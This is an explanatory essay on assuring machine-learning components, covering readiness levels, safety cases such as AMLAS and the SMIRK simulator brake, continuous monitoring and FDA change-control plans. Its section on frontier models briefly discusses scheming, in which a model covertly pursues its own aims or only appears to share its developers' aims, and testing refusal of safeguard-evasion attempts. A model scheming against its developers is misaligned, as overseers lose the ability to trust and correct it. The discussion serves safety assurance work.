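At level 5 the research group hands the technology to the people who will turn it into a product. By then the team must have finished every check it promised at level 2, and the panel reviews the first draft of the product requirements. An aircraft engineer would find this order strange, because the product requirements come after the model has worked on real data. Lavin and colleagues want this gate to be hard to pass because passing it commits the organisation to paying for the engineering.

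At level 6, engineers write the code that users will run, and the team tests the model on deliberately altered inputs and on data from new sources. The key decision is where and how the model will run, for instance on the cart's own computer or on a server. This decision belongs at level 6 because earlier the team would be guessing at what the product needs, and later a change could delay the release. The panel reviews the code, the new product requirements and the design of the data pipelines, and must also check compliance with the law.

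At Level 7, the team integrates the model with existing systems. Lavin and colleagues want infrastructure engineers and machine-learning engineers to do this together, because software engineers alone may not notice when a model depends on unstated assumptions about its inputs. The team sets aside a "golden dataset" for comparing each version of the model with the previous one. It also runs metamorphic tests, which check how outputs relate to one another when nobody knows the right answer for every input. For example, if the cart's detector finds a person in an image, it should still find one in the mirror image. Other tests check the data directly, so the team can find faults without waiting for accuracy to drop. The panel reviews the tests and the data pipelines, perhaps with a scorecard such as the ML Test Score.

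At level 8, which the article calls "mission-ready" and the preprint "flight-ready", the panel represents everyone with a stake in the system. It reviews the evidence for every technical and product requirement. The key decision is whether and when to deploy. By this time the team should have run the model in the background on live inputs and planned a limited release. Level 9 is deployment. The system's owners and other stakeholders continue to review the system at regular intervals and may return parts of it to lower levels.

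### Cards and planned returns

A document called a TRL Card accompanies the technology from level 0 upwards. It names the owners and reviewers and gives the versions of the code, model and data. It also records what the people who trained the model usually know but don't write down, such as the model's assumptions, the biases in its data and the unusual cases it handles badly. A product manager who joins at level 4 can read about the researchers' level 1 assumptions in a page or two.

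In the requirements documents, each entry carries a risk score:

risk = probability of failure × value

The value is a whole number from 1 to 10. A part with a value of 8 and a 5 per cent chance of failing would score 0.4. The score helps a panel decide what to look at first, but nobody knows a learned component's chance of failing. It depends on the conditions the model will operate in, and early in a project it is a guess.

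Lavin and colleagues call a return to an earlier level a switchback. A team may go back because it has discovered a technical gap, typically from level 4 to level 2. A panel may also send a component back, often because of money or timing. The scheme prescribes other switchbacks in advance, such as one from level 9 to level 4 for feedback from the field. In every case the component loses its level and has to pass the gates again, so a switchback is more demanding than training on more data. Just before release, the meteor project's team sent a new way of learning from unlabelled footage back from level 8 to level 7. It had raised the scores slightly, but the team deferred it to the next version so that the current one could go ahead.

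A team that uses an existing model can start partway up the levels, but it can't skip any after that. It also shouldn't drop back to a level it never worked at. For example, a group that started at level 4 with a downloaded network may have nobody who can do the research that level 2 involves.

Once the system is in use, any change to a component must go back to level 7 or earlier. On a plain reading, retrained weights count as a change, so the team runs the retrained model against the golden dataset, repeats the integration tests and faces the level 8 decision again. This clearly addresses the problem that a retrained model is in effect a new component. It is also burdensome, because each retraining would need a go decision from a panel of all the stakeholders, and Lavin and colleagues set out no shorter review for routine updates.

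### A brain-tissue model at the gates

The article's fullest example is a model that helps pathologists examine brain tissue for cancer. It began at level 0 with mathematical research on hyperbolic geometry, in which the available space grows much faster with distance than on a flat surface. This geometry suits branching hierarchies, and the researchers found that a model using it sorted unlabelled data into a hierarchy by itself. Reviewers identified image analysis as a promising use. At level 2, the team generated synthetic images with known features, found that the model could pick out unusual ones, and decided to go on to applied development.

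Between levels 3 and 5 the project settled on two applications, brain tissue and defects in metal surfaces. Early trials and reviews showed that users would need to see why the model flagged an image and how confident it was, and that an expert had to stay involved. The work at level 2 had already pointed towards confidence scores, because the method was probabilistic from the start. The data checks also raised the concern that pathologists might submit only the slides they found difficult, so the model would see a different mix of images from the one it was trained on. A good score on held-out test data would not have revealed this problem, because it lay in how people would use the product.

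Lavin and colleagues reproduce part of the model's card from level 4. It lists an accuracy above 97 per cent on the five main types of brain cancer and a running time of about one second per slide. It also records the assumption that images in use come from exactly the same sensors as the training images, and notes that a change of imaging source would require retraining the full model. A review panel should care more about the sensors than the accuracy figure, because a hospital with another scanner could not rely on that figure. The card names the product owner and reviewer as S. Wozniak and S. Jobs, so it is at least partly a mock-up.

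At level 6 the medical project split. Product work continued while some researchers went back to look for better ways of processing the data. A partner pharmaceutical company then took over the model to build it into its own software. Lavin and colleagues report that the documentation eased the transfer, but they give no results from clinical use, so readers cannot tell from this case whether the reviewers raised the right questions. The metal-inspection version did reach deployment. The balance between false alarms and missed defects differed between sites, and the team added recalibration to its automated release process.

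### A buyer's list and a planner's gates

The US Navy buys systems from contractors, so its engineers need to know what to demand. Bruce Nagy, a research engineer at the Navy's weapons centre at China Lake, proposed requirements for AI systems in *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems* (2022). A CDRL is the list of documents a contractor must deliver. At the time, Nagy knew of no official guidance on how to judge the quality or quantity of training data. He developed his own over two years on a mock project in which two robots delivered packages and a planner chose their routes based on crime and weather. His proposal does not represent Navy policy.

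Nagy's slides of the same title (2022) set out fourteen tasks over five stages: requirements, architecture, algorithm design, coding, and test and evaluation. Nine of the tasks apply at the requirements stage, and several return later. The contractor must first explain why the function needs a learned component and why it needs the proposed degree of autonomy. Nagy says the contractor should write ordinary code if the training set would contain every case that can ever occur. MLTRL has no gate devoted to whether a learned component is needed, which is a gap because its projects often begin with a method and then look for a use for it.

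Other tasks concern the data. Before training, the team ranks the attributes that should matter for recognising each class, so that reviewers can compare the training set with the ranking. The team also sets test data aside before any developer has used them and states how often values will be missing in operation. A buyer can check all of this from the documents without understanding the network.

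The number of tasks depends on how much confidence the buyer wants. The contractor works through all five stages at the highest of five grades, but completes only the first four tasks, all at the requirements stage, at the lowest. Aviation more sensibly starts from the hazard. Here, hazard analysis appears only in the top two grades, so a project at the middle grade, which Nagy labels "confident", could complete every recommended task without one.

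Soundaramourty and colleagues at Cisco designed their gates for planning. They argue that a team can't estimate an AI project at the start and should estimate it again at each of five gates: data, evaluation, safety, cost and speed, and release. The data gate resembles the Data Readiness Review suggested for European space projects. To pass it, the team needs representative samples, a profile of missing and extreme values, and a map of unusual cases. At the evaluation gate, it needs a baseline score with confidence intervals and a set of tests to repeat after every change. At the safety gate, it needs a record of observed errors and a plan for dealing with them. After each gate, the managers decide whether to proceed, change direction, reduce the scope, pause or stop.

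Giving evaluation its own gate, before safety, is a good idea that MLTRL lacks. A panel can't judge whether a safeguard works until the team has a trustworthy way to count failures. But the three acknowledge that they have not validated the method, and their only worked example is an invented assistant for technical support staff. The initial estimate for that project is six to eight weeks, and the gates add 11 to 14 more. The total would be 17 to 22 weeks, but the revised estimate is 12 to 16, which is possible only if much of the extra work overlaps.

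### Who has tested the ladder

Lavin and colleagues call their approach "proven", but the evidence comes mainly from their own projects, which include the inspection models, the meteor detector, a recycling app, a particle-physics simulator and a system for medical diagnosis. They often describe what would have gone wrong without the gates. For instance, they say the meteor team "likely would have overlooked" methods for dealing with unbalanced data if people from other fields had not reviewed the work. That may well be true, but no comparable team did the same work without MLTRL, and people careful enough to hold ten reviews might have found those methods anyway. None of the accounts describes a project that a panel stopped.

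Trials by anyone else are hard to find, though other researchers have used similar levels to label finished work. In *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders* (2026), a systematic review of research on treating patients through electrodes in the brain, two reviewers independently graded each study on a nine-level scale adapted for machine learning. When a study reported too little to decide between two levels, they chose the lower one. This shows that outsiders can apply such a scale, but it is not evidence that passing through gates improves a product.

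Even the labels are less reliable than they look. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, point out that outsiders can rarely apply MLTRL, because the evidence for a level is in a company's internal records. They also found no public collection of systems with agreed levels for checking a grader. When they had one language model grade the same ten graduate theses on different scales, the average was 4.7 on NASA's original levels and 6.2 on a European adaptation for AI. On the European scale, the model put one thesis at level 7, which means a prototype working in its real environment, because its author had reconstructed a single object with a real camera. Vasquez and colleagues attribute this to the way a single model weighs everything at once, and human graders might be stricter. Still, a manager told that a component is "at level 6" should ask which scale was used and what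 evidence supports the grade.

The evidence about reviews in general is somewhat better. In *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software*, Wu (2024) interviewed eleven developers and machine-learning scientists from nine companies, for one to two hours each, about known difficulties in building products with learned components and whether the conventional V-model would help. Most valued design reviews as a way to get comments from people inside and outside the team. One described a text tool that was meant to run its model when the user clicked "save". The model did so well that the team decided to run it after every new word instead. On launch day requests rose sharply, and several engineers had to drop their work to deal with it. The interviewee agreed that a written comparison of the two options, reviewed beforehand, could have prevented this.

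The interviews also support the complaint about fixed sequences. Some participants thought it unrealistic to estimate a model's effects accurately at the design stage, and several had seen results in live use differ from those in offline tests. Wu derived eight propositions from the interviews, including that data should be treated as a separate component with its own requirements, validation and monitoring, and that every level of testing should have a named owner. Wu also lists weaknesses of the V-model, including heavy documentation and difficulty moving back from design to requirements, which switchbacks are meant to allow.

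The study is small, and Wu found participants through personal contacts and contacts of contacts, mostly speaking to one person per company. Wu knew of no organisation that had adopted the V-model for machine learning, so the participants were largely judging an idea. Their answers support holding early reviews with outsiders present, but can't show that ten levels work better than five reviews. The wider literature has the same weakness. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, finds that research on how teams should develop such systems consists mostly of literature reviews, interviews, surveys and reports from single organisations, with hardly any comparable experiments.

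Without waiting for a trial, a project can adopt the parts of MLTRL that take little effort, such as requiring real data before committing to a product and writing a card that names the sensor. I would be more careful with Lavin and colleagues' suggestion that managers use readiness levels as performance targets to be reached within a given time. Such targets give a team, and any colleagues on its panel, a reason to accept doubtful evidence. MLTRL does little to prevent this, because it leaves each organisation to work out the details and sets no common pass marks. At level 8 the panel checks that every requirement has some evidence behind it, but it has no method for judging whether the evidence as a whole shows that the system is safe enough to use.

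## Reviewing an argument for safety instead of a checklist

Even after the panel for the warehouse cart has received every document it asked for, including the requirements, the data report and the test results, it still has to decide whether they show that the cart is safe in this warehouse. A standard list of documents can't settle that, because the people who wrote the list never saw the warehouse. The same person detector, with the same paperwork, could be safe on a cart that a laser scanner can also stop, but unsafe on a cart without a scanner.

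*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of models that predict which COVID-19 patients in intensive care will die. These models are highly sensitive to a hospital's admission criteria, which vary with demand and capacity. Only a reviewer who knew how the hospital would use the model would think to ask about bed capacity. Test scores can also hide how dangerous a model's errors are. A network that reads a 40 mph sign as 30 scores the same as one that reads it as 70, but the second mistake is much more dangerous.

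Checklists work for conventional components because engineers have decades of experience with how they fail. They know why a brake test matters, so a panel can rely on the list without going through the reasoning each time. Nobody has that much experience with learned components, so supporters of safety cases want the team to write down why its evidence supports its claim of safety. The panel can then judge the reasoning as well as the evidence.

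*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in Britain's nuclear industry. It also cites evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation. In this notation, the main claim is at the top of a diagram and branches into smaller claims, and each branch ends in evidence such as a test report. Assumptions and justifications have their own boxes. A reviewer can point to any line in the diagram and ask why the lower box supports the upper one.

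### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, from the University of York, applies this approach to a single learned component, mainly one that learns from labelled examples and stops learning before use. Each of its six stages ends with a written argument, so the end of a stage is a natural place for a gate, although the guidance doesn't prescribe any gates. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) is a later journal version.

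In the scoping stage, the team claims that, in a defined environment, the component meets the safety requirements assigned to it. The evidence begins with descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component's role. If another part of the system or a human can catch the component's mistakes, the requirements can be less demanding. The team assumes that the engineers responsible for the whole system assigned the right requirements, and those engineers have to justify the requirements in their own safety case. If an analysis of the model's outputs reveals a new kind of failure, the work goes back to those engineers, because they may have to rate a hazard as more serious.

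Next, the team turns the assigned requirements into targets measurable on a model, and claims that the targets preserve the original intent. Experts can review the targets, or engineers can simulate a system that meets them and check whether it behaves safely. The simulation is useful because it doesn't need a trained model. If the simulated system causes accidents, the team has to rewrite the targets, preferably before it pays for any data.

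Hawkins and colleagues accept that data can't guarantee a safe model, so the development team claims only that its data are good enough to make one possible. The team checks whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and keeps a log of how it collected and altered them. Since complete coverage is rarely possible, the team can leave a gap if it explains in writing why the gap doesn't matter. Otherwise it has to collect more data.

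AMLAS groups training and tuning data into one set and adds a second set for developers to test candidate models. The people who collect the held-out test data are supposed to look for realistic ways to make the model fail.

In the learning stage, the team claims that it developed the model properly. It presents the results on the second data set and a log explaining its choice of model, settings and software. If no candidate model meets the targets, the team must return to the data or the requirements. For example, if most errors occur in bright sunlight, it might collect more images of sunny scenes.

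During verification, the team claims that the model meets each safety requirement on data the developers have never seen. The evidence can be test results, mathematical proofs or both, together with a log showing that the testers worked independently. For more critical models, the testers may need to belong to a separate organisation. A failure can send the team back to the data, the training or even the requirements, but adding the failed images to the training set isn't enough, because the new model may learn those images and still fail on others like them. The team also claims that the test platform sufficiently represents the real one, but Hawkins and colleagues don't develop the argument for this claim.

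Finally, the team claims that the component still meets its requirements inside the finished system and will continue to meet them in use. It tests the system in realistic scenarios, predicts the errors the model will make, and shows that the system can detect and tolerate them. For instance, if the model misses a pedestrian for a few frames, the car can keep treating the person as present, because people don't suddenly disappear. If the car's computer is too slow to run the model, the team may have to develop another model. The team has to repeat this stage every time it updates the component.

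AMLAS calls for 34 documents and other items in all, so a careless panel could still treat it as a checklist.

### An emergency brake in a simulator

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues describe what they believe was the first complete application of AMLAS by people who had not invented it. SMIRK is an emergency brake for cars that exists only in a simulator. A radar looks for objects on a collision course. If a collision is less than four seconds away, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A runtime guard then examines any detection, and the car brakes as hard as it can if the guard accepts it. Unusually, part of the guard is a neural network that compresses the image of the detected object and tries to reconstruct it. If the reconstruction is poor, the guard treats the object as unlike the training data and rejects the detection.

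The team identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian, and braking when there is no pedestrian to avoid. Missing a pedestrian is more likely to cause a death, but the driver can still brake, whereas the driver can do nothing about unexpected braking. The team kept the operational design domain deliberately easy, with a rural single-lane road, clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

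All the images came from the simulator. The team sent eight human figures through 616 scenarios each, varying their speed, direction and distance, and added 100 scenarios with spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders. It assigned different figures to each data set. The people in the held-out images were a businesswoman, a boy and a male construction worker, none of whom appeared in the training data. Engineers from a company that had not developed the model led the final tests, on 208,884 images:

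| Measure | Limit applied | Network alone | With the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections as a share of images, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements with the guard on. Without it, the network made too many false detections. About half were pyramids, and most of the others were children whom the network had found but outlined badly.

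The team also ran the whole system through 25 simulated scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 combinations to cover every pair of conditions. The car began braking at the first opportunity each time, but it hit the pedestrian in two scenarios. In one, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car barely slowed from 16 metres per second. In the other, it slowed from 11 metres per second to about 3. Both runs met the team's criterion, because SMIRK is required to brake, and braking can't always prevent a collision. SMIRK never braked for a cone or any other shape.

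Borg and colleagues acknowledge several limits to this evidence. The simulator contains only what someone puts there, so the network encountered little of the clutter it would have to ignore on a real road. All the pedestrians had the same radar signature and all the shapes shared a simpler one, which may have affected the results. The guard's neural network was unreliable for objects closer than ten metres, so the team switched it off at that range. The team has not systematically examined how much of the safety case would apply to a real car, and it warns that nobody should ever install SMIRK in one. The industrial partners were so worried about liability that the project largely removed the record of who had contributed what, which makes it harder for a reviewer to check the testers' independence.

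### How a reviewer attacks the argument

A reviewer might begin by looking for missing hazards. SMIRK's requirements cover only upright people, so they leave out someone who has fallen in the road. The reviewer should also ask what would happen at dusk, which is outside the operational design domain. An early version of the guard examined the whole image and showed promise in detecting nightfall or heavy fog. But it couldn't reliably reject the simple shapes, so the final version examines only the detected object and loses some protection against darkness and fog.

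Next, the reviewer can check whether each piece of evidence supports the claim above it. Under the requirement behind the last row of the table, 99 per cent of five-image runs must contain no more than one miss. That allows 1 per cent to fail, but the team judged the results against a limit of 3 per cent. With the guard on, 2.3 per cent failed, so SMIRK does not meet the requirement as written. The network alone meets this requirement but makes too many false detections to meet all the others.

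The results for the individual figures show a more serious problem. The guard rejected 2,762 correct detections, all within 50 metres, of which 2,546 were of the construction worker and only 13 were of the businesswoman. Presumably his work clothes looked too different from anything in the training data. Since the three figures appear in roughly equal numbers of images, the guard rejected nearly 9 per cent of the images of him at that range. This exceeds the 7 per cent limit on missed pedestrians, although the average over all three figures is below it. Once the guard rejects an object, it also keeps rejecting it in later images.

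In the simulated driving tests, the car did brake for the construction worker in all four scenarios that included him, and in slightly altered repeats. This is somewhat reassuring, but a panel should want many more tests with people in work clothes, who are often on the road. Borg and colleagues list partly hidden pedestrians and distant children among the known errors, but not the worker.

Safety engineers call such objections defeaters. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, such as the rejected construction worker. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt a claim that doesn't show it to be false. Evidence gathered under other conditions usually raises this kind of doubt. SMIRK might work well with realistic radar signatures, but these tests can't show that it would. The team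 can answer an undercutting defeater with better evidence, but if a rebutting defeater stands up, the team has to change the system or weaken the claim.

### The problem of confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues against basing American regulation on safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She summarised her objections in a system safety mailing list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to find supporting evidence and overlook evidence against it. Leveson thinks most of the published safety cases she has seen are incorrect for this reason, and that reviewers have the same bias. She prefers prescriptive rules based on what has gone wrong before.

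The standard example is the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. According to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the accident report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor and described a "culture of paper safety". Leveson has also written that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement". The accident rates are weaker evidence than the Nimrod report, because offshore drilling is dangerous however a government regulates it.

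Defenders of safety cases accept part of the criticism. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, two of whom helped write AMLAS, consider the risk of confirmation bias a credible objection. They also acknowledge that very little research has tested whether safety cases work.

Advocates of safety arguments usually try to counter bias by making the search for objections part of the work. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) notes that outside reviewers are a good defence against bias but mostly arrive towards the end of a project. It recommends recording objections, called defeaters, throughout the project, and even writing a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a form for each doubt, with its source and the claims it affects, so that reviewers can tell an observed failure from a hypothetical one. *How do practitioners gain confidence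 in assurance cases?* (2024) reports that practitioners have used defeaters on real systems, but this alone doesn't show that the systems became safer.

SMIRK suggests that ordinary independent review is not enough. The project held two formal inspections of its specifications, had a separate group of engineers do the verification and submitted the safety case to peer review. The wrong limit still appeared in the published results. It may have been a slip, but the project's reviewers shared its goal of producing a complete safety case and had little reason to look for faults that would delay it. An outsider can find the mistake, however, because the team published its requirements alongside the results. A review panel could improve on this process by asking one member to write the countercase and withholding approval at the gate until the team has answered it.

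Leveson's alternative is also harder to apply here, because prescriptive rules depend on precedent and learned components have a short history.

### Safety cases for general-purpose models

SMIRK has one function and a narrow operating environment, but the large language models behind chatbots can write software, advise patients or help with a chemistry problem, and their developers can't foresee every use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed safety cases for the most capable of these models, both for companies' own decisions and for government regulation. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have written safety case templates and sketches, including one for arguing that a model can't carry out dangerous cyberattacks.

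Feakins and colleagues, who also work at York, think much of this work uses the term "safety case" without enough of the method. They mainly object that developers build the model first and then argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers also test finished engines, but their safety argument depends on design decisions made years earlier as well. A safety case for a language model should likewise cover the choice of training data and methods, and the team should maintain it until the model is withdrawn.

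Feakins and colleagues also find the hazards poorly defined. Some researchers count only catastrophes, with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches that level. They also found that one published template linked the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks directly to evidence, without stating the reasoning between them, so a reviewer couldn't challenge that reasoning.

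Other critics doubt that developers should write safety cases at all. Feakins and colleagues report the view of Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that safety cases harm people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development. A careful team would work this way, but a company with a release date may follow the method less faithfully. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, take this danger more seriously and want developers to face opponents whose goal is to find gaps in the case.

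Feakins and colleagues illustrate their approach with an argument that a model will not lead to a catastrophe. The argument covers the danger that the model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the danger that it only appears to share its developers' aims. For each, they list controls during development, at release and afterwards. In a simpler example about weapons, they assume developers can't remove all the relevant information from the training data. Developers therefore train the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests, add further safety training for the requests that still get through, and name someone to accept the remaining risk.

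The argument is easy to follow, but its evidence comes from existing research rather than from tests of one particular model. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced the rate of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. A panel would need to know whether the same training had worked on the model under review, and whether the tests resembled the way people would use that model. The example shows how to organise a safety case, but it does not contain enough evidence for a panel to approve a model.

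AMLAS would be difficult to apply to a general-purpose model. The scoping stage needs a defined environment and requirements from a wider system, and a general-purpose model may have neither. Feakins and colleagues note that there are no established industry standards from which to derive safety requirements, so companies mostly set their own thresholds for release. The usual calculation of risk, probability times severity, also fails if the possible harm is human extinction, because if the severity is infinite, even a negligible probability gives an infinite risk. Feakins and colleagues suggest the British principle of reducing risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. But if the harm is infinite, no cost is too high, so the principle sets no stopping point.

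Reviewers may also lack the material they need. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal to a leading machine-learning conference, considers the claim that a model refuses 99 per cent of attempts to get around its safeguards. To check this, a reviewer needs the prompts, the scoring rules and the exact model version. The developer typically withholds the prompts and provides no scoring rules. There can be good reasons to keep such prompts from the public, but a developer could show them to a review panel in confidence. The panel for SMIRK's safety case could have inspected all 185 gigabytes of its data.

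## Replacing one-off gates with continuous checks

A safety case for the warehouse cart would cover one file of weights in one warehouse. If the team retrains the person detector, the cart no longer carries the component that the panel approved. If the warehouse gives its staff orange overalls, the weights stay the same, but the detector was tested on people who dressed differently. In both cases the go decision is out of date, and a team that held its last review months ago may not notice. Some engineers therefore want programs to check every version before release and to keep checking it in use.

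Regulators have usually assumed that products stay the same. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, FDA evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged afterwards. Alenezi instead writes the aim as a condition that has to hold at every moment t:

c_t ∈ A(S_t)

The configuration c_t is everything that determines the system's behaviour at time t, including its code, data and weights. The current specification S_t consists of evaluation data and a limit for each measure of quality, and A(S_t) is the set of configurations that stay within those limits. A gate checks only once whether c_t is in A(S_t). Retraining then changes c_t, and new conditions of use change what S_t ought to contain.

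Experience with medical devices gives this argument some support. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices that FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, most commonly because of diagnostic or measurement errors, and about 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Some of these faults were probably unrelated to machine learning, but many problems that the regulator's review had not revealed emerged in the first year of use.

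### Google's 28 tests

Much of the current practice goes back to Google, where Breck, Cai and colleagues set out 28 tests for machine-learning systems in production in *The ML Test Score* (2017), with seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point if a system runs it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals. A team with 7, 6 and 5 points for the first three groups but only 1 for monitoring scores 1, which Breck and colleagues consider a sign of possible serious holes in reliability. They rate a score above 5 as exceptional.

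Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 Google teams about their list of tests and found none that more than 80 per cent of the teams had implemented. One team running a worldwide service realised during the interview that it had no way of noticing poor predictions in a single country. Another found a completely untested thousand-line file that prepared its model's inputs. So the list helped even experienced teams find omissions, but the study did not measure whether teams with high scores had fewer failures.

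The tests also come from a setting where mistakes are found quickly and do little harm. One of the systems behind them predicts which advertisements people will click on, and the right answer is known within moments. With a device that reads scans, mistakes take longer to find and can do more harm.

### From a new version to full release

Suppose the cart's team has retrained the detector on more images of crouching people. Automatic checks on the data come first. The team writes down what it expects, such as the size of an image or the share of images that contain a person, and a program rejects any batch that doesn't fit. Another program then tests the new model and passes or rejects it. Breck and colleagues recommend setting limits for separate groups of cases as well as for the average, because overall accuracy can rise by 1 per cent while accuracy in one country falls by half. They suggest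 an absolute limit, such as an error rate below 5 per cent in every group, and a tighter limit on how much worse the model may perform on any group from one version to the next.

In current practice, a pass is a statistical judgement. Alenezi calls a gate sound if the chance of accepting an unacceptable version is no higher than a stated figure. That figure applies to one attempt. If it is 5 per cent and the team keeps retraining until a model passes, the gate will eventually accept an unacceptable one, especially if the team uses the same test images for every attempt.

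Next, the team can use shadow deployment, in which the old and new versions receive the same live images but only the old one controls the cart. When the two agree on whether a person is present, they are either both right or both wrong, so the team can compare their error rates by examining only the disagreements. The method works less well for a component that controls movement. If the new version had been in control and braked earlier, the cart's camera would have captured different images from then on, and the log doesn't contain them.

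The third step, called a canary release, is to release the new version to a small share of carts or users and increase the share gradually. This often reveals mundane but serious problems, such as older computers being unable to load the new model. Many of the Google teams relied on this step, usually because their release software made it easy. One team without such software had tried it once and found it so painful that they never intended to do it again.

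Monitoring continues after full release. The error rate is the most direct measure, but the team may not know for some time which answers were wrong. So it also watches the inputs and outputs for distribution shift, a difference between the data the model was built on and the data it now receives. A program might compare the average brightness of this week's images with that of the training images, or raise an alarm if the detector suddenly reports half as many people as usual. Breck and colleagues also want teams to check that the software prepares inputs the same way in training and in use. Such discrepancies had caused failures at many Google teams, yet few tested for them.

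These indirect measures can raise false alarms or miss real problems. New lamps may change the brightness of every image without causing any errors. Conversely, a hospital's scans may look the same as before while a new treatment changes what they imply about patients' futures. Alenezi cites experiments by Rabanser and colleagues in which many practical methods for detecting shift failed silently, and concludes that teams have to test the detectors too.

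If something goes wrong, the team returns to the previous version. Breck and colleagues advise practising this when there is no emergency. Since 2017, engineers have learned to restore the whole configuration, because old weights combined with new image-cropping code may form a system that nobody has tested. The records must therefore show which code, data and settings belonged to each release. Teams have also connected the steps so that an alarm can automatically start retraining, testing and release, with human approval only for consequential changes. For products based on language models, they apply the same controls to the written instructions and the documents the model searches.

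### How long it takes to notice

Monitoring takes time because errors are rare. Suppose a hospital uses software that sorts scans into normal and abnormal, and has accepted an error rate of 1 per cent. The team wants an alarm if the rate rises to 2 per cent. It will tolerate a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm while the rate is still 1 per cent, and it wants an 80 per cent chance of an alarm once the rate is 2 per cent. The usual approximation for the number of cases is:

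n = [(1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 × √(0.02 × 0.98)) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)]²

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5 per cent and the 80 per cent. The square roots express how much the results vary by chance at each error rate. The sum in the round brackets is 0.2816, which gives 28.16 after division by 0.01 and 793 when squared. The team therefore needs about 800 cases with known outcomes. It would expect 8 errors among them at the accepted rate and 16 at the doubled rate, and it would raise the alarm at 13. (With such small counts the approximation is slightly off, and the real chance of a false alarm is about 6 per cent.)

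If the hospital reads 40 scans every working day and learns the right answer the same day, it collects 800 cases in 20 working days. But if the right answer comes from an examination six months (130 working days) later, the alarm comes after 150 working days, when the software has read 6,000 scans and made about 120 errors instead of 60. A team that retrains every month would already have replaced the software six times without knowing whether the new versions had the same fault.

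Releasing the new version to only 5 per cent of patients, or two scans a day, changes the figures as follows:

| Share of scans | Outcome known | Working days until the alarm | Extra errors by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Same day | 20 | 8 |
| All | After six months | 150 | 60 |
| 5 per cent | Same day | 400 | 8 |
| 5 per cent | After six months | 530 | 11 |

When outcomes arrive immediately, the small release doesn't reduce the number of extra errors, because the team still needs 800 cases. When outcomes are late, the small release helps a great deal, but the test takes two years. Staged release works much better against large faults. A version that was wrong one time in five would produce 13 errors in about 65 scans.

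The team can shorten the wait by asking specialists to read a sample of scans again. Their answers come within days, but specialists also make mistakes, possibly the same ones as the software. Testing more often also produces more false alarms. If the team repeats a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate every month, a healthy component has a 46 per cent chance of setting off at least one alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). After a few false alarms, staff may start ignoring them.

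### Approving changes in advance

Under MLTRL, every retrained model goes back to level 7 and then to a panel for another decision. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) instead lets a manufacturer describe future changes when it first applies to sell a device. If FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without a new application for each one.

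A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists each intended change, how often the manufacturer expects to make it, and whether software or people will implement it. It also states whether all devices will change in the same way or some hospitals will get their own version. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate it and update the devices, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance. The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

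FDA illustrates this with a hypothetical monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms while keeping its ability to detect instability within a fixed margin of the original device's. If a retrained version meets both criteria, the manufacturer may release it. In a second scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer can't sell the device for that purpose without a new application, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

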